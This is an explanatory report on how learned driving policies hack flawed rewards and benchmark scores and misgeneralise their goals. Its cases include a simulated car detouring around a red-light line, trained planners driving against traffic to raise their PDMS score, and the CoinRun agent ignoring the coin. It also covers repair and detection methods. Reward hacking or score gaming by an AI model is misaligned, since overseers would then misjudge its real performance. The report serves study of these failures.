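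### Red lights, stop signs and crosswalks

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 16% of them, the policy used a loophole in the simulator, which represents a traffic light as a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

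The sizes of the penalties may explain why this could increase the total reward. At the test settings, a vehicle loses 1 point for crossing the line but about 0.5 for a two-second detour, if the direction penalty applies in the oncoming lane. For half of the vehicles in training, the weight on that penalty was at most a tenth of its maximum, so they lost 0.05 or less for the same detour. Waiting for green would avoid both penalties, but it delays every later waypoint.

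The other 84% occurred because the training simulator and CARLA apply different rules. The training simulator penalises a car if any part of it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line. A car that crosses on yellow and is still entering when the light changes breaks only CARLA's rule. Raising the training penalty would not fix this, because the training simulator never applies it in that situation.

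Gigaflow ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled the lights and their penalty in much the same way. Training therefore doesn't always exploit a loophole in the reward. Gigaflow's larger network, longer training or other reward terms may explain the difference, but the Tartu experiment didn't test these separately.

The team also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to respond to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. CARLA requires a stop at every stop sign. The policy had instead learned to stop when that helped it avoid a crash, which is close to what a yield sign requires.

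But further tests showed that the policy had not learned to yield properly either. The team built 63 scenes in Tartu where a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although it had priority. When the team hid the stop lines, which show who should go first, the policy's yielding changed in only one scene, so the cars had learned to avoid each other without using the lines. That worked because the same policy drove both cars, but a human on the main road would not expect to give way.

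At crosswalks, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. The team counts passing behind as yielding. The collision penalty gives the car little incentive to stop instead, because passing behind someone avoids a crash without much delay.

Some rule-following did emerge. In 127 of 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes before turning, though it often waited until 1–3 seconds before a left turn.

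| Failure | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Driving around the red stop line | Exploited loophole | Penalise driving through the junction on red from any lane |
| Still entering the junction when the light turns red | Mismatched definition | Use the same red-light rule in training and testing |
| Not stopping at a stop sign | Missing reward term | Mark stop signs separately on the map and penalise passing without stopping |
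| Ignoring priority at a junction | Missing reward term | Penalise failing to yield, or add human driving data |
| Driving past a waiting pedestrian | Missing reward term | Penalise passing people who are waiting to cross |

The missing terms also make the reward hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, since a car can save time by ignoring priority. But fixing the stop line would not protect pedestrians, and adding a pedestrian penalty would not prevent the detour. Some terms are also hard to write. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded, so they suggest combining self-play with human data for that behaviour.

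Larger weights on existing reward terms would help only up to a point. In training, vehicles with a very low weight on leaving the road left it more often, but the rate stopped falling above a weight of 0.25. A high collision weight also can't protect a vehicle from other vehicles. In 49% of collisions, at least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of vehicle pairs include such a vehicle.

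### What happens as policies become more capable

The loophole in Tartu was accidental, but in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately built flawed rewards and trained policies of different sizes on them. One experiment simulates cars merging onto a highway from a ramp. The policy controls the acceleration of some cars, and the Intelligent Driver Model controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

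Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which outnumbered them, never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the people on the ramp were stuck.

In an invented example, one car merges and all 11 cars then drive at 20 m/s, so the average speed is 20 m/s and each car takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If the merging car stays on the ramp instead, the other ten can drive at 25 m/s, which raises the average speed of all 11 to 250/11, or 22.7 m/s. But if the blocked car waits ten minutes before driving its kilometre in 40 seconds, the average trip time rises to about 95 seconds.

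As the networks grew, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, sometimes abruptly. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. They complicate testing because a small policy can look safe even when a slightly larger one exploits the proxy reward. The true reward also fell when the team let the traffic policies choose their acceleration more precisely, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

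| Flaw in the traffic reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Across the nine flawed rewards, which also covered a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game, the true reward fell in five cases and changed suddenly in four. A flawed reward is therefore not always harmful, even for a capable policy. The comparison with Gigaflow is consistent with this, since the larger and more thoroughly trained system exploited the red-light line less. But designers can't rely on a proxy just because it usually agrees with the true reward. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the experiments, even for some policies that hacked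 the proxy.

### When a benchmark score becomes the reward

Researchers can train a system directly on a driving benchmark's score. This usually raises the score, but whether the driving also improves depends on what the score measures.

The problem appeared with displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the recorded human one, before reinforcement learning on benchmark scores became common. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a planner that receives the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data, so it can't detect pedestrians. On the nuScenes benchmark, its average displacement error was about 20% lower than that of planners with full perception. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that even planners with cameras relied mostly on the car's own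 motion when they received it. A reward based on displacement error would encourage the same shortcut, although these planners learned by imitation and so weren't reward hacking in the usual sense. Such a reward would also score KE:SAI's swerve off the road higher than its safe slowdown.

*SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula for NAVSIM's score, PDMS, which avoids that fault:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

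NC is the score for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the road, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Researchers now use scores like these in training as well as testing. *LaWanle* lists AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 among the driving models fine-tuned with rule-based scores as rewards.

PDMS gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), Zhu, Qu and colleagues tested this omission by shifting planned paths sideways into oncoming lanes while keeping the speeds the same. They compared 42 pairs of plans that matched on the other parts of the score. The wrong-way plans covered 8.8 m against traffic on average, but their PDMS differed from that of their paired plans by only 0.00002.

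A further test compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used PDMS directly as their reward. Qwen-Drive used a similar reward with different weights and a bonus for staying close to the recorded path.

| Planner | PDMS | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter, radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
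| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The two ReCogDrive planners scored higher but drove in the wrong direction more often, kept to their lanes less well and planned much shakier paths. Qwen-Drive changed in the same ways, but less, and its change in how often it drove in the wrong direction could be due to chance. NoRD improved on all four measures. Zhu and colleagues point out that it started from a lower score and had more room to improve. NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of paths based on human driving, which may have kept it from producing shaky plans.

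The comfort term did little to discourage shaky driving because it is pass/fail, and only 0.14% of the evaluated plans failed it. Once a plan passes, making it smoother earns no extra reward. NAVSIM also scores the motion that results when a simulated controller follows the plan, and the controller smooths out much of the shaking. In one scene, a visibly wobbling plan scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878.

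Zhu and colleagues then tested the planners in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half second. In one version a simulated controller steered the car along each plan, and in the other they removed the controller so that the car moved exactly as planned.

| Planner | Change in PDMS after training, with the controller | Change without it |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
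| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

Reinforcement learning cut Qwen-Drive's departures from the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised them from 26 to 111 without it. The increase came from repeated planning, since removing the controller barely changed the score when the car followed its first plan throughout. In an earlier run without the controller, 83% of the plans included slowing down in the next second. But in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment, so the car kept delaying the slowdown.

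The gains from reinforcement learning were large in the version with a controller, which may be closer to reality because a real car has one. So these results don't show that reinforcement learning made the planners worse overall. But three of the four planners had gains that depended on the simulated controller, and a real one won't behave exactly like it.

Training on PDMS can also improve driving under a different score. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a network to predict PDMS and uses its predictions as the reward, which raised a planner's closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive from 40.2 to 51.4. Bench2Drive scores whole drives by its own rules, so exploiting the PDMS formula can't account for the whole gain.

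Waymo's rater feedback score, which compares a plan with up to three paths that human raters have scored, also has loopholes. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two. The score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the path in between can deviate without lowering the score. It also counts only the best match among the rated paths, so a policy can overfit to whichever path is easiest to copy. The paper's training reward instead checks the position every second from one to five and averages over the raters' paths, giving more weight to those they scored highly. The test still uses the original score.

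*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that, in simulated traffic, an early version of its model raised its return on a speed-related reward by making most of the vehicles it controlled stand still. The return alone looked like success, but a count of stalled vehicles revealed the problem.

### Adding terms and keeping some measures out of training

The simplest repair is to add what the reward lacks. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, so that using the oncoming lane would no longer avoid the cost. NAVSIM's second version does something similar for its score:

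EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

DDC measures whether a plan drives in the correct direction, TL whether it obeys traffic lights, and LK whether it keeps to its lane. EC is a stricter measure of comfort that compares consecutive plans. Suppose a plan drives against traffic but scores 0.8 for progress and full marks on the other PDMS terms. Its PDMS is 11/12, or about 0.92. If its direction score is 0, its EPDMS is also 0.

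Zhu and colleagues also ran the second version's full test, which includes extra views around the recorded drive. On this test, the gains of both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive were within the margin of error, while NoRD's score rose from 0.178 to 0.257. But when the team rescored the original plans with EPDMS, both ReCogDrive planners still came out ahead despite their worse lane keeping, because their other gains outweighed it. A new term has an effect only if its weight is large enough, and designers can add only the terms they think of. Checks like those of Knox and colleagues can find some omissions before training starts.

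Keeping some measures out of the reward also helps. A count of stalled vehicles is useful partly because training never rewarded the policy for lowering it. If designers added it to the reward, they would need another measure to check the result. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) describes a different compromise, using PDMS as the planning reward only in the first phase of training. The second phase rewards a good endpoint and gives no reward to a plan that fails the collision or road check.

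Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both a score based on real recordings and one from a reactive closed-loop test, and treating NAVSIM results as proxy evidence. The AlpaSim challenge tests policies on thousands of private scenes in ten countries. KE:SAI and its partners give each team the same fixed number of official submissions, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the test by trial and error. The private scenes protect against memorising the test, but a flaw in the scoring formula would still affect every scene.

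Another possible check is to compare a new policy with one that people already trust. Pan and colleagues measured how differently two policies choose actions in the same situations, and used the difference to flag policies that might be hacking. On the ramp with average speed as the proxy, one of their detectors ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Another reached 71% on the same task but only 57% on a different one. No detector worked well on all five tasks.

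### Repairing the reward with human feedback

Learning a whole reward from human preferences takes many comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, keeps the designer's reward and learns only a correction:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here g is a neural network that starts at zero, and s′ is the situation that follows action a. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and shows people that policy's drives next to those of a reference policy, which can be an older policy or a set of simple rules. It then trains g on people's preferences between the drives.

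Suppose the red-light detour earns 1.0 and waiting at the light earns 0.8, but people prefer the car that waits. Under the usual preference formula, they would choose waiting only 45% of the time. A correction of −2 for the detour raises this to 86%. Adding 2 points for waiting would fit the preference equally well, but it could encourage cars to wait when they don't need to. The training objective therefore has two extra terms. One discourages corrections to drives that the original reward already ranked correctly. The other discourages corrections to the preferred drive when the ranking was wrong, so training mostly lowers the reward for bad behaviour.

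This suits rewards that are too generous, like the points in CoastRunners. The extra terms fade over the rounds, so the method can still correct a reward that is too harsh. On the flawed rewards from Pan and colleagues' experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the alternatives with far fewer preferences. But a formula generated those preferences, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with inconsistent human raters. People can correct only what they notice in the drives they compare, and they may never see a loophole that appears in one drive out of a thousand.

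### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Instead of correcting the proxy, designers can train a policy that does reasonably well under many possible true rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), by Liu, Sun and Zheng, assumes that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy on the driving of a reference policy. Training then looks for the policy with the best return under the worst reward R that fits this assumption:

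max over π of min over R of J(π, R)

With the rewards scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, this becomes maximising

r·E[R_proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[R_proxy]²)

E[R_proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much its mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's, and the second part of the formula penalizes the new policy for that difference. This penalty counts about half as much as the proxy reward when r is 0.9, and more than three times as much when r is 0.3, the value Liu and colleagues used for the traffic task.

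If the reference policy never enters the oncoming lane, the worst plausible reward for doing so has no lower limit, so the method strongly discourages the red-light detour. It would also discourage crossing the centre line to pass a broken-down van, unless the reference policy sometimes did that. The guarantee covers only policies that limit themselves to behaviour the reference policy also shows, and the method has to estimate χ² from samples. In the experiments, some trained policies still entered situations the reference policy had never visited.

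Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalises departures from the reference policy, and competitive true returns. Choosing r is difficult because nobody can measure a correlation with an unknown reward. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when r is unknown.

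Training against a wide range of possible rewards can also make the policy too cautious. A second version of the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. The designer can then see from the worst-case weights which parts of the reward are most vulnerable. But this version lost some of its advantage when the test reward included a feature missing from training, as happens when commute time matters but the designer has listed only speed.

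## Can a correct signal still teach the wrong lesson?

If two rules produce the same actions in every training scene, they get the same return, even when the reward is perfect. Imitation has the same limit, because both rules match the expert equally well. The difference appears only when the car meets a situation where the rules produce different actions, which may first happen on the road.

### Two rules that fit the same data

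Suppose a car trains in traffic so dense that at every red light there is another car in front with its brake lights on. The reward correctly penalises running red lights, but the rule "stop when the car ahead shows brake lights" earns the same reward as "stop at red lights". If the car learns the brake-light rule, it will drive through a red light on an empty road because there are no brake lights ahead.

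A very small model shows how training could end with either rule. Let R be 1 when the light is red and 0 when it isn't, let B do the same for the brake lights, and let the probability of braking be

P(brake) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w_R·R + w_B·B + b

Training adjusts the weights w_R and w_B and the constant b. In the training traffic R always equals B, so the two weights affect the output only through their sum.

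| w_R | w_B | b | Brakes at a red light behind a braking car | Brakes on a clear road at green | Brakes at a red light alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | −4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 7 | −4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 4.7% |

All three settings fit the training data equally well, and more hours of the same traffic would not change that. The learning algorithm and the strength of each cue determine which setting training reaches. If both weights start at zero, gradient training raises them equally and ends near the middle row. But brake lights may be a stronger cue, because they are close and directly ahead. If B is 3 instead of 1 when the brake lights are on, w_B grows three times as fast and multiplies an input three times as large, so the brake lights end up with nine tenths of the influence. The car then brakes at a lone red light only 3.9% of the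 time.

A few lone red lights in training would make a large difference. The model already gets ordinary stops 98% right, so they hardly change its weights, while a lone red light changes w_R about 53 times as much as an ordinary stop does. If 2 stops in every 100 are at a lone red light, those two initially change w_R more than the other 98 combined.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training with PPO, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the team put it in random reachable places.

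The trained policy still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Moving right had earned the same reward as getting the coin and was apparently easier to learn. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation.

Counting collected coins understates the problem, because a player running right will hit some by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a policy trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may come from the trained policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco's team similarly compared their trained policy with one that couldn't see the coin. The trained policy missed the coin less often, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

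The team also examined the value network, the part of PPO that estimates future reward. It gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the team made the end wall permeable, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. Although both networks had trained on the same rewards, the value network had wrongly learned to value reaching the wall, while the policy had wrongly learned to move right.

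Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere. Other tasks need more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

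In some cases the training data do not determine what the right goal is. The same team trained a policy to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the reward had never distinguished the two.

### Telling it apart from reward hacking

An experimenter can distinguish reward hacking from a misgeneralised goal by putting the car in a situation where cues that coincided in training separate, and still measuring the training reward. The score will be high if the policy is hacking its reward and low if it has a misgeneralised goal.

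| Behaviour at a lone red light | What the training reward records | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drives around the end of the stop line, as in the Tartu simulator | No red-light penalty | Reward hacking |
| Drives smoothly through the junction | A red-light penalty | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Weaves, or stops in odd places | Penalties of several kinds | Loss of driving skill |

The second and third rows both have low rewards, so the experimenter also has to judge whether the car is driving competently towards some goal. The experimenter can test this by changing the cues one at a time. If the car ignores red lights when no other car is braking, but stops at green lights when a car in the next lane brakes, it is probably responding to brake lights.

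Langosco's team also turned this judgement into a calculation. They compare two probabilities for a recorded path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p_agt is the probability that a goal-seeking agent would produce the path, averaged over possible reward functions R. p_dev is the same probability averaged over arbitrary policies d, most of which have no particular goal. The weights η give the prior probability of each reward or policy. If the training reward is low but p_agt is higher than p_dev, the policy looks competent but misdirected. In a small grid world, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-seeking agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the one-cue-at-a-time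 test is more realistic for a driving simulator.

### When extra information makes driving worse

In imitation learning, the expert's actions can all be correct without showing the reasons for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera with both the road and the dashboard in view. When the human driver brakes for a pedestrian, a light on the dashboard comes on. A network can learn to predict most of the braking from that light and ignore the pedestrian. When the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a network that brakes only in response to the light never brakes. The network would drive better if the dashboard were covered during training.

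Causal confusion means treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the cause of that action. To test for it, de Haan's team trained identical networks on the same demonstrations of several control tasks and games, with and without an added display of the previous action. In the game Pong, the network with the display predicted held-out expert actions better but scored fewer points when it played. In other tasks, the network with the display needed many more demonstrations or failed completely.

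Wang and colleagues compared two driving networks in the video game GTA V, one that received the car's past path and one that did not. The network with the past path predicted the demonstrations better, but it drove a little over half as far and needed 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30 for the other. It also had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38, but the collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own.

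An open-loop test would have picked the worse driver in both experiments. In such a test, the dashboard light or past path comes from the recorded expert's driving, so the misleading cue stays reliable.

### Repeating the previous action

In the copycat problem, a common form of causal confusion, the policy learns to repeat the expert's last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a car waiting at a red light. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so designers often give the policy several. But two frames also reveal what the expert was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing.

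Suppose a recording has ten steps a second and shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, then driving for 30 seconds. A policy that always copies the previous action is wrong once in 600 steps, when the light turns green. A policy that responds to the light and is right 99% of the time is wrong six times. Training therefore favors the copying policy, which would wait at the light forever in closed loop, where the previous action is its own.

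To detect copying, Wen's team trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. If a policy copies earlier actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. They were, on all six simulated robots the team tested. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the error in predicting the policy's actions was about an eighth of the error in predicting the expert's. The more predictable a policy was relative to its expert, the lower its reward tended to be, and some of the simulated cheetahs never started running.

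Removing the history made the policies worse on five of the six robots, because a single frame does not show how fast the joints are moving. The team instead trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy has to discard only the information about the previous action that the current action does not contain. On a two-legged walker, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. These robots received joint positions as input. With camera images, the improvement was not yet significant, which limits what can be concluded about driving.

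In a car, the current speed can have the same effect as the previous action. Cars in most recorded driving keep roughly the same speed, so a policy can predict the recordings well by holding its current speed. It can then brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

### Steering at the route marker

A driving policy also needs a route. Many CARLA systems receive it as target points, which lie in the centre of the lane about 30 m apart on average. The expert's path always passes through these points, so steering straight at the next one often matches what the expert did.

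Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, exposed this target point bias by forcing cars out of their lanes. The planned paths bent towards the nearest target point, even though the cars were in positions unlike any in training. Near a point, this helps by returning the car to the lane centre and correcting the small steering errors that build up in imitation. It fails when the point lies around a corner. If the road runs 20 m ahead and then 20 m to the left, the midpoint of a straight line to a point at the end is 10 m from both stretches of lane. The researchers found that two leading systems cut turns this way and drove into the oncoming lane.

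They also replaced the target points with commands such as "turn right", which give no positions, and then tried other changes to the network that used target points.

| Version | Route completed | Driving score | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 56% | 32 | Not listed |
| Target points | 84% | 39 | 1.04 |
| Target points, locations preserved | 93% | 43 | 0.55 |
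| Same, with shifted camera views in training | 90% | 49 | 0.10 |

The difference between 56% and 84% suggests how much the policy relied on the points to stay on its route. The original network averaged its grid of visual features into a single list, which lost most of the information about where things were. In one of the cut turns, the network's map of the road was quite accurate, but the planned path did not follow it, so better perception alone would not have fixed the error. The third version, whose planner could look up individual locations in the grid, followed the road more reliably. The last version added views from a camera moved sideways and rotated, with the path corrected to match. Driving scores varied by 6 to 9 points between training runs, so the fall in collisions is better evidence than the rise in score from 39 to 43.

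*LEAD* (2025) still finds the bias in systems that use existing countermeasures, and attributes it largely to giving the planner too little information about the route and integrating that information poorly. A summary in KE:SAI's *Talks* says that denser target points, together with an expert that reacts only to what the learner can see, sharply reduced infractions. Since *LEAD* made both changes, that reduction does not measure the effect of the target points alone.

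### KE:SAI's open recipe

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) describes a camera-only driving policy trained by imitation on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. Training takes less than a day on eight processors, and the release includes the code and the trained network. To prevent both shortcuts, KE:SAI withholds the inputs that make them possible until the network has learned to work without those inputs.

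In the first stage the network learns only perception, by mapping the road and locating objects. In the second it learns to plan a path and receives the car's speed, but no target points. The third stage adds target points at 40, 60 and 80 m along the route. The perception network is frozen by then, so training with these points can't change it. Training also hides each point 91% of the time. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the samples, and in those the planner has to plan from the images and speed.

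Withholding target points creates a new problem at junctions. Some recorded drivers went left and others right, and a planner trained to minimise its average error may choose a path between the two. KE:SAI uses a diffusion planner, which generates a path from random noise and can learn several possible paths, then output one of them.

The policy also receives a camera frame from one second earlier to counter the copycat problem, so it can estimate the motion of other cars from the images instead of relying on its own speed. A second frame can also reveal the previous action, as it did for Wen's robots, so it isn't enough on its own. Learning perception first gives the planner useful information about the scene before the speed is available.

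The project's log covers more than 50 experiments, including failures. For example, with the same amount of computation, giving the planner target points from the start worked less well than adding them only in the last stage.

KE:SAI reports that, on six benchmarks, a single set of weights performs about as well as the best published policies trained only by imitation. It also reports better performance than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving. These comparisons do not show how much of the result comes from suppressing the shortcuts, because the systems also differ in their data and networks.

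### What each remedy can separate

More varied data helps only if the variation separates the intended lesson from the wrong one. The 100,000 CoinRun levels in the replication had many different obstacles, but the coin was always in the same place. New towns and weather would not help the car that follows brake lights unless the data also included red lights that it reaches before other cars. Tests need the same kind of variety. Fail2Drive, also summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, pairs CARLA routes to compare familiar situations with new ones. Leading policies had memorised how to avoid particular obstacles and ignored unfamiliar ones.

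Removing a misleading input can work even if the misleading cue and the correct one always appear together in training. A network that can't see the dashboard light has to find another way to predict braking. But the designer has to know which input is misleading and be able to remove it safely. Hiding brake lights from a car would force it to learn about red lights, but would also remove its warning that the car ahead is slowing on an open road. KE:SAI's partial removal is a compromise that works well for target points, because the recorded human path still provides the right answer when they are missing.

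Researchers can intervene by deliberately changing a cue and observing the effect. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any combination of its inputs hidden, let it act with different combinations and kept the combination that earned the most reward. Thirty inputs allow about a billion combinations, so they estimated each input's contribution instead of trying every combination. On two simple control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance in tens of attempts. It worked less well when each input mixed several features of the scene, as raw camera pixels do. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead changed the state in which a task starts. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, but they tested it only on two simple control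 tasks.

Hiding different inputs from the policy does not help if the test traffic has the same flaw as the training traffic. If there is a braking car at every red light, a policy that sees only the brake lights earns as much reward as one that sees only the signal. To tell the two policies apart, the experimenter has to remove the car ahead.

Closed-loop training separates cues that depend on the policy's own actions. When the policy drives, the dashboard light comes on only when the policy brakes, and copying the last action leaves the car stuck at a green light, where it loses reward. But closed-loop training does not separate cues that the simulator always presents together. The CoinRun policy trained entirely in closed loop with a correct reward, but none of its actions could move the coin. A driving policy could likewise train for billions of steps without encountering a lone red light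 unless someone had put one in the simulator.

The new cases may not need labels or rewards. The 2023 replication of CoinRun also tested an agent called ACE, which continued learning on levels with randomly placed coins but received no reward information there. The paper reports that ACE learned to seek the coin. It still had to encounter levels where the coin was not at the end.

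## How do training signals shape what a perception system detects?

Most perception networks learn from labelled images rather than from rewards for driving. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows when the network mislabels an object or misplaces the box around it. The loss determines which mistakes training corrects most strongly, and these are not always the ones that cause crashes.

The usual loss for labels is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the image shows a pedestrian and the network gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The average loss over many images is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies. If 5% of the dim shapes with a certain look are pedestrians, the best output for such a shape is a 5% probability of "pedestrian".

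For boxes, the loss often uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0, when the boxes don't overlap, to 1, when they match exactly. Neither loss accounts for the car's speed or how the planner will respond to an error.

### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

At some point the system has to decide whether a doubtful shape counts as a pedestrian. Suppose a missed pedestrian costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_false. If the shape has a probability p of being a pedestrian, reporting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_false and ignoring it has an expected cost of pC_miss. Reporting is cheaper when

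p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should report any object whose probability of being real is above 1/101, or about 1%.

In an invented example, a detector examines 10,000 doubtful shapes, of which 415 are pedestrians. It gives 8,000 of the shapes a 0.5% probability of being a pedestrian, 1,500 a probability of 5%, 300 a probability of 40% and 200 a probability of 90%, and these probabilities are accurate.

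| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 235 | 20 |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 115 | 200 |
| 100 times | 0.99% | 40 | 1,625 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0 | 9,585 |

If training penalized missed pedestrians and false alarms equally, the car would fail to brake for more than half of the pedestrians. If it penalized a miss 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm, the car would brake for shadows, and another driver would eventually rear-end it.

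The right threshold also changes with distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop within 60 m by braking gently, at about 1.6 m/s². If the penalty is 1 for a needless gentle stop and 100 for a miss, the car should start slowing when the probability of a pedestrian reaches 1%. To stop within 15 m, it has to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is dangerous if someone is following closely. If the penalty for that false alarm is 50, the threshold rises to 33%. A perception system that passes on only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" has to use one threshold for both decisions, so giving the planner the probability is better.

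Engineers can also build the costs into training by multiplying the loss on pedestrians by a weight w. The network's best output for a shape with a true probability q is then

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If training weights pedestrian examples 10 times as heavily as other examples, a shape with a 5% chance of being a pedestrian gets an output of 34%. That output is no longer the probability that the shape is a pedestrian, so setting the detection threshold as if it were counts the extra penalty for misses twice. A weight of 10, combined with a threshold that treats a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, gives the same decisions as treating a miss as 100 times as bad.

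### Visual shortcuts

A detector can use the background as evidence. Suppose a blurred upright shape is 20 times as likely to appear in images with a pedestrian as in images without one. If one crosswalk image in 10 contains a pedestrian, the shape has a 69% probability of being a pedestrian. If one motorway image in 10,000 does, the probability is 0.2%. A system that reports pedestrians above a 1% threshold would detect the person at the crosswalk but miss a person who looks the same on the motorway.

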